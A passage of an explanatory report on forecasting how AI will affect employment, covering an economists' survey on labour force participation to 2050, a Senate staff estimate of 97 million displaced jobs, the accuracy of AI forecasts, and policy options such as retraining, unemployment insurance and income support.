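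Pooling several forecasts usually improves accuracy. Suppose three people give an event chances of 20%, 50% and 80%, and it happens. Their Brier scores (squared errors, so lower is better) are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, which average 0.31. The average of their forecasts, 50%, scores 0.25. An average forecast never scores worse than the average score of the individual forecasts. The third person scored better than the average forecast, but nobody could have known that beforehand without a record of that person's earlier forecasts.

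Superforecasters finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, or did very well on a similar public site. They tend to stay accurate from year to year, but they earned their records mainly on geopolitical questions that were resolved soon after they made their forecasts. Their records are therefore only weak evidence that they can predict employment in 2050.

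### What economists expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, including Tetlock, surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the invited experts completed it. The economists who took part were younger and less experienced than those invited, but reweighting the answers to correct for this made little difference.

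The researchers described three levels of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost any freelance programming job that takes a person five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, including all clerical work. The scenarios cover AI's capabilities but not how many employers use it.

The main measure was labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in early 2025. The table gives the economists' average probabilities and their median forecasts for 2050. (The figure for participation under moderate progress comes from the trade publication HCAMag.)

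| AI progress by 2030 | Probability | Participation in 2050 | Unemployment in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 59.2% | 5% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 57.0% | 6% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 55.0% | 6% |
| Economists' overall forecast | | 58.3% | 5% |

By 2030, the economists expect participation of 61.5% with slow progress and about 59% with rapid progress.

Karger and colleagues estimate that rapid progress would lead to the loss of about 10 million jobs by 2050. They multiplied the 4.2-point difference between slow and rapid progress by 270 million adults, which gives about 11 million, and rounded down. They call these lost jobs, but the number also includes people who retire early or never look for a first job, so it isn't a forecast of job displacement.

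Unemployment hardly rises in these forecasts, presumably because many people without work stop looking for it. A rate of 6% is too low to set off one of the American triggers for extended benefits, which requires 6.5%. Millions of people could therefore leave the labour force without setting off that trigger.

The range around the medians is also wide. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, gives the economists' typical 10th and 90th percentiles for participation in 2050 with rapid progress as 45.5% and 61%. Participation would be almost unchanged from today at 61%, but at 45.5% the labour force would have about 45 million fewer people than if today's rate had continued.

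Karger and colleagues also combined the economists' full ranges of forecasts, which keeps the extreme views that a median removes. The combined forecast gives about a 14% chance that participation falls below 45% if progress is rapid. Multiplying this by the 14% chance of rapid progress gives about a 2% chance that both happen, and governments insure against disasters less likely than that.

### The policies that respondents preferred

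The respondents also judged six policies. The table shows the four that deal most directly with work and income. The last column gives the economists' median forecasts of each policy's effect on participation in 2030. For two of the policies, the forecasts depend on how fast AI progresses.

| Policy | Economists in favour | Public in favour | Effect on participation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
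| Retraining worth up to $25,000 a year for two years | 71.8% | 78.5% | +0.5 to +1 |
| Unemployment benefit of 75% of earlier pay for up to 18 months | 62.3% | 64.0% | 0 |
| $1,000 a month for every adult | 37.4% | 47.9% | −2 |
| A guaranteed public job at $15 an hour or more | 13.7% | 57.1% | +1 to +2 |

The economists may be too optimistic about retraining. An extra percentage point of participation is about 2.8 million people. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues' study of federally funded training in the United States covered only 1.9 million periods of training over twelve years, and many of those trainees would have found work anyway. A programme would have to be far larger or far more effective to do what the economists predict.

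The researchers also asked about support for each policy without specifying a scenario. Economists who supported retraining were therefore mostly supporting it for the future they think likely, in which AI changes the economy slowly. Several economists wrote that rapid AI progress might overwhelm retraining programmes.

### Public warnings and their dates

Company leaders have made much more alarming predictions. In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In June, Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, predicted that AI could eliminate half of all white-collar jobs in the United States within a decade. Elon Musk said in 2024 that "probably none of us will have a job", but gave no date.

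Amodei's warning covers May 2026 to May 2030, so only the earliest date has passed. Unemployment is far below 10%. In August 2026, ThePrint's *Why AI hasn't triggered the predicted white-collar layoffs* (2026) put it near record lows across the advanced economies. The warning about beginners looks more accurate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found an 11% fall in young people's employment in exposed jobs. That is far less than half, and AI may explain only part of it, but Amodei was right to worry about entry-level jobs in particular.

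Nobody can give these warnings a Brier score, because "could" is consistent with any outcome. If Amodei had put a 60% chance on unemployment reaching 10% by May 2030, his forecast would score 0.16 if it did and 0.36 if it did not, and officials could compare that score with other forecasters' scores.

Predictions with firm dates have done badly in one tally. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), an anonymous website, tracks 12 prominent predictions about AI. By mid-August 2026 it had graded five, and only one had come true. The failures included AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. The sample is tiny, and the site deliberately picks the most attention-grabbing claims. But Hinton's case shows the risk of acting on a confident date, because a country that had stopped training radiologists would probably be short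 of them now.

### How Senate staff counted 97 million jobs

*The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (October 2025) estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, far more than the economists estimated. Senator Bernie Sanders's minority staff on the Senate HELP Committee wrote the report.

They took 15,638 tasks in 774 occupations from O\*NET, the federal database behind most exposure scores. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 how far technology could automate each task within ten years, with four possible answers: not at all, with a person involved, partly or fully. They averaged the answers for each occupation, counting core tasks double, and converted the result into a percentage of workers displaced. They then multiplied that percentage by the number of people in the occupation in 2023 and added up the results, which gave a total of 97 million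 displaced workers.

The Senate staff therefore present an exposure score as an estimate of job loss. If AI could do 66% of the work of a region's 1,000 office clerks, their method would give 660 lost jobs. The staff did not estimate how many employers would buy the software or how demand for the work would change, and their description of the method omits how they converted the scores into percentages of workers.

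The results for individual occupations are hard to believe. The staff estimate that 83% of customer service representatives will lose their jobs within ten years, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a 5.3% fall in their employment. The Bureau may well be too cautious, but the staff also expect AI and automation to replace 40% of registered nurses. The choice of model could also change the results a great deal, as Yin and colleagues found with other exposure scores.

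The staff acknowledged some of this, writing that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and calling the result one possible future, in which corporations push ahead aggressively. These caveats were not widely repeated. According to the report's subtitle, AI "could destroy" nearly 100 million jobs. *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, repeated the figure in its headline, and Sanders published an article for Fox News the same day. Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) also put the number in its headline, though the story described the analysis as "ChatGPT-based".

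The staff used the 97 million figure to argue for a 32-hour working week, a tax on robots, worker-elected company directors, better unemployment insurance and other measures. They did not use it to work out the size or cost of any of them. Better unemployment insurance and notice of smaller layoffs would be useful even if AI displaced only one million people, and the proposed ban on share buybacks has little to do with how many people are displaced. The figure drew attention to the proposals but did not help legislators choose among them.

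### Faster AI does not settle how many jobs go

Forecasters have been too cautious about the technology itself. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd, who writes about AI and had been more optimistic than most, had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

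Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. This is consistent with the poor results on the anonymous website, because a prediction that comes true a year late still counts as a miss.

Other checks found that forecasts of AI progress were roughly right or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the actual result was 40.7%. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario of very fast progress and found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace they predicted. They later raised this figure to about 75%.

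Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment by now, even though they underestimated what AI could do. Employers take time to use new abilities and don't always use them to cut staff, so forecasts that underestimate AI's abilities don't necessarily underestimate job loss.

The survey by Karger and colleagues supports the same conclusion. About 57% of the variation in the economists' forecasts of participation in 2050 came from each economist's own uncertainty about what would happen at a given level of AI progress, and 40% came from disagreement among economists about the same question. Disagreement about how fast AI would progress accounted for only 0.2%. Some economists may have imagined a more capable AI than others when they read the same scenario, so the true share is probably larger, but it would have to be many times larger to change the conclusion.

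If the economists became certain of rapid progress, their median forecast for 2050 would fall by 3.3 percentage points, from 58.3% to 55.0%. Most of the uncertainty would remain, because the typical 80% range within the rapid scenario covers 15.5 points.

Todd's findings are still a reason to put the chance of rapid progress above 14%, and so to take the worst outcomes more seriously. The absence of large job losses so far also does not prove that the economists are right about 2050. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have stayed too close to the historical data shown in the survey.

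### Warnings that change the outcome

A forecast of job loss can also turn out wrong because people believed it and acted on it. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that policymakers who ask what will happen overlook how much the outcome depends on what they do.

Suppose forecasters give a 70% chance that at least 600 of a region's 4,000 clerks will be out of work next winter. In response, the region's employment agency finds new jobs for 300 clerks before their employers dismiss them, and only 400 are out of work that winter. The forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49, although 700 might have been out of work without the agency's help. A newspaper could reasonably report that the forecast failed, and the agency might have trouble getting money after the next warning.

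Warnings can also cause the harm they predict. In France, employers feared that naming a job as fragile would make their staff leave.

Forecasters can reduce the problem by giving two probabilities, one if the agency acts and one if it doesn't. Only the forecast whose condition comes true can be scored. Karger and colleagues did this when they asked what participation would be with and without each policy. Comparing the region with similar ones that did nothing would also help.

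Anyone whose forecast of job losses fails can claim that the warning prevented them. A simple test of this claim is whether the response to the warning was large enough to have prevented the losses. If unemployment is still 4% in 2030 and Congress has done little more than change the rules on layoff notices, Amodei's warning can't be the reason unemployment stayed low.

### Planning for several futures

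Scenario planning is a way to prepare for several possible futures without choosing one forecast. O'Reilly's *Scenario planning for AI and the jobless future* describes the usual method. A planner picks two important uncertainties, such as how quickly AI becomes able to replace human work and how quickly employers adopt it. Combining two possible outcomes for each gives four futures, and the planner looks for actions that make sense in all of them.

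The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology that will spread gradually, favour policies that would be helpful whichever view of AI proves right. Carnegie Endowment (2026) takes a similar approach after comparing the views of people who are alarmed, patient or excited about AI and jobs. It recommends better data, and trials of wage insurance and practical training.

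The regional agency could apply this to the two invented courses for clerks, a short one costing $2,000 and a long one costing $8,000. The table shows the total net gain from training all 4,000 clerks now, assuming the same costs and benefits as before.

| Share of clerks who lose their jobs | Short course for everyone | Long course for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −$0.7 million | −$18.4 million |
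| 15% | +$1.9 million | −$7.2 million |
| 50% | +$11.0 million | +$32.0 million |

The short course does reasonably well in every row, and the most it can lose is small. The long course is better only if the expected share of clerks losing their jobs is above about 26%. Someone who thinks a 50% loss quite likely would therefore call the short course a mistake. (The long course would probably be worth less than this if half the region's clerks were looking for work at once.)

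### The case for acting now

On 13 July 2026 a group of economists published a statement calling for faster preparation, signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). The signatories warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with large-scale job displacement among the risks. Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, said "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

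The statement includes no forecast of job losses and no specific policy. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) attributes the broad agreement to this vagueness. The economist John Cochrane objected that policymakers were being urged to act "before they have any idea what they're doing", and said he was glad nobody had steered the development of the steam engine. Daron Acemoglu, a signatory, replied that AI needs redirecting because companies are trying to build systems that displace people.

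Cochrane's objection is a good argument against steering the technology, since a government would have to know which kinds of AI will be harmful. It is a much weaker argument against insurance. A legislature can improve unemployment benefits without predicting anything about AI, and better benefits cost little if few people need them.

People can also support acting now without expecting rapid change. The Carnegie Endowment places Acemoglu in the patient camp with Narayanan and Kapoor, yet he signed the statement.

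The task force set up by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) and NVIDIA made the same case for urgency. SCSP's *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026), published in May, argued that the country does not have "the luxury of waiting for certainty". The task force's aims, according to SCSP's *AI & the Future of Work*, include defining the skills that future jobs will need and connecting employers with educators. These would help if AI mainly changes jobs, but a better list of skills won't be much use if AI removes most of them. The changes to unemployment insurance that the task force later recommended would help in either case.

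### When robust measures are too small

Measures that make sense in every scenario tend to be modest, because an expensive one would be wasteful if few jobs disappeared. They may therefore fail if many jobs do. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) says that if AI can replace human labour across most of the economy, retraining and help with finding jobs may not restore full employment. Governments might then have to consider slowing or staging the introduction of AI.

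If a government paid $2,000 a month to everyone who had lost their place in the labour force, supporting 10 million people would cost $240 billion a year. Supporting 45 million, roughly the economists' 10th-percentile forecast under rapid progress, would cost about $1.1 trillion, while fewer people would be paying tax on wages. No plausible expansion of ordinary unemployment insurance would cover that amount.

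Brookings describes larger proposals, including taxes on companies' use of AI and public funds that would give citizens a share of the wealth AI creates. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) sets out different policies for successive waves of economic change, so that a government could postpone the most expensive policies.

A government can prepare for the extreme case without paying for it yet. It could pass a law that sets out the payments and the taxes to fund them, and build a system that can pay every adult quickly. This would cost far less than the payments, and the system would also be useful in an ordinary recession.

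Some policies, however, need preparation before large job losses occur. A public fund has to own shares before it can pay out their profits, and if it buys them only after AI has displaced millions of workers, the price will probably already reflect the gains from AI. A tax on AI use could start in the year the losses appear, but only if the tax authority already has a way to measure that use.
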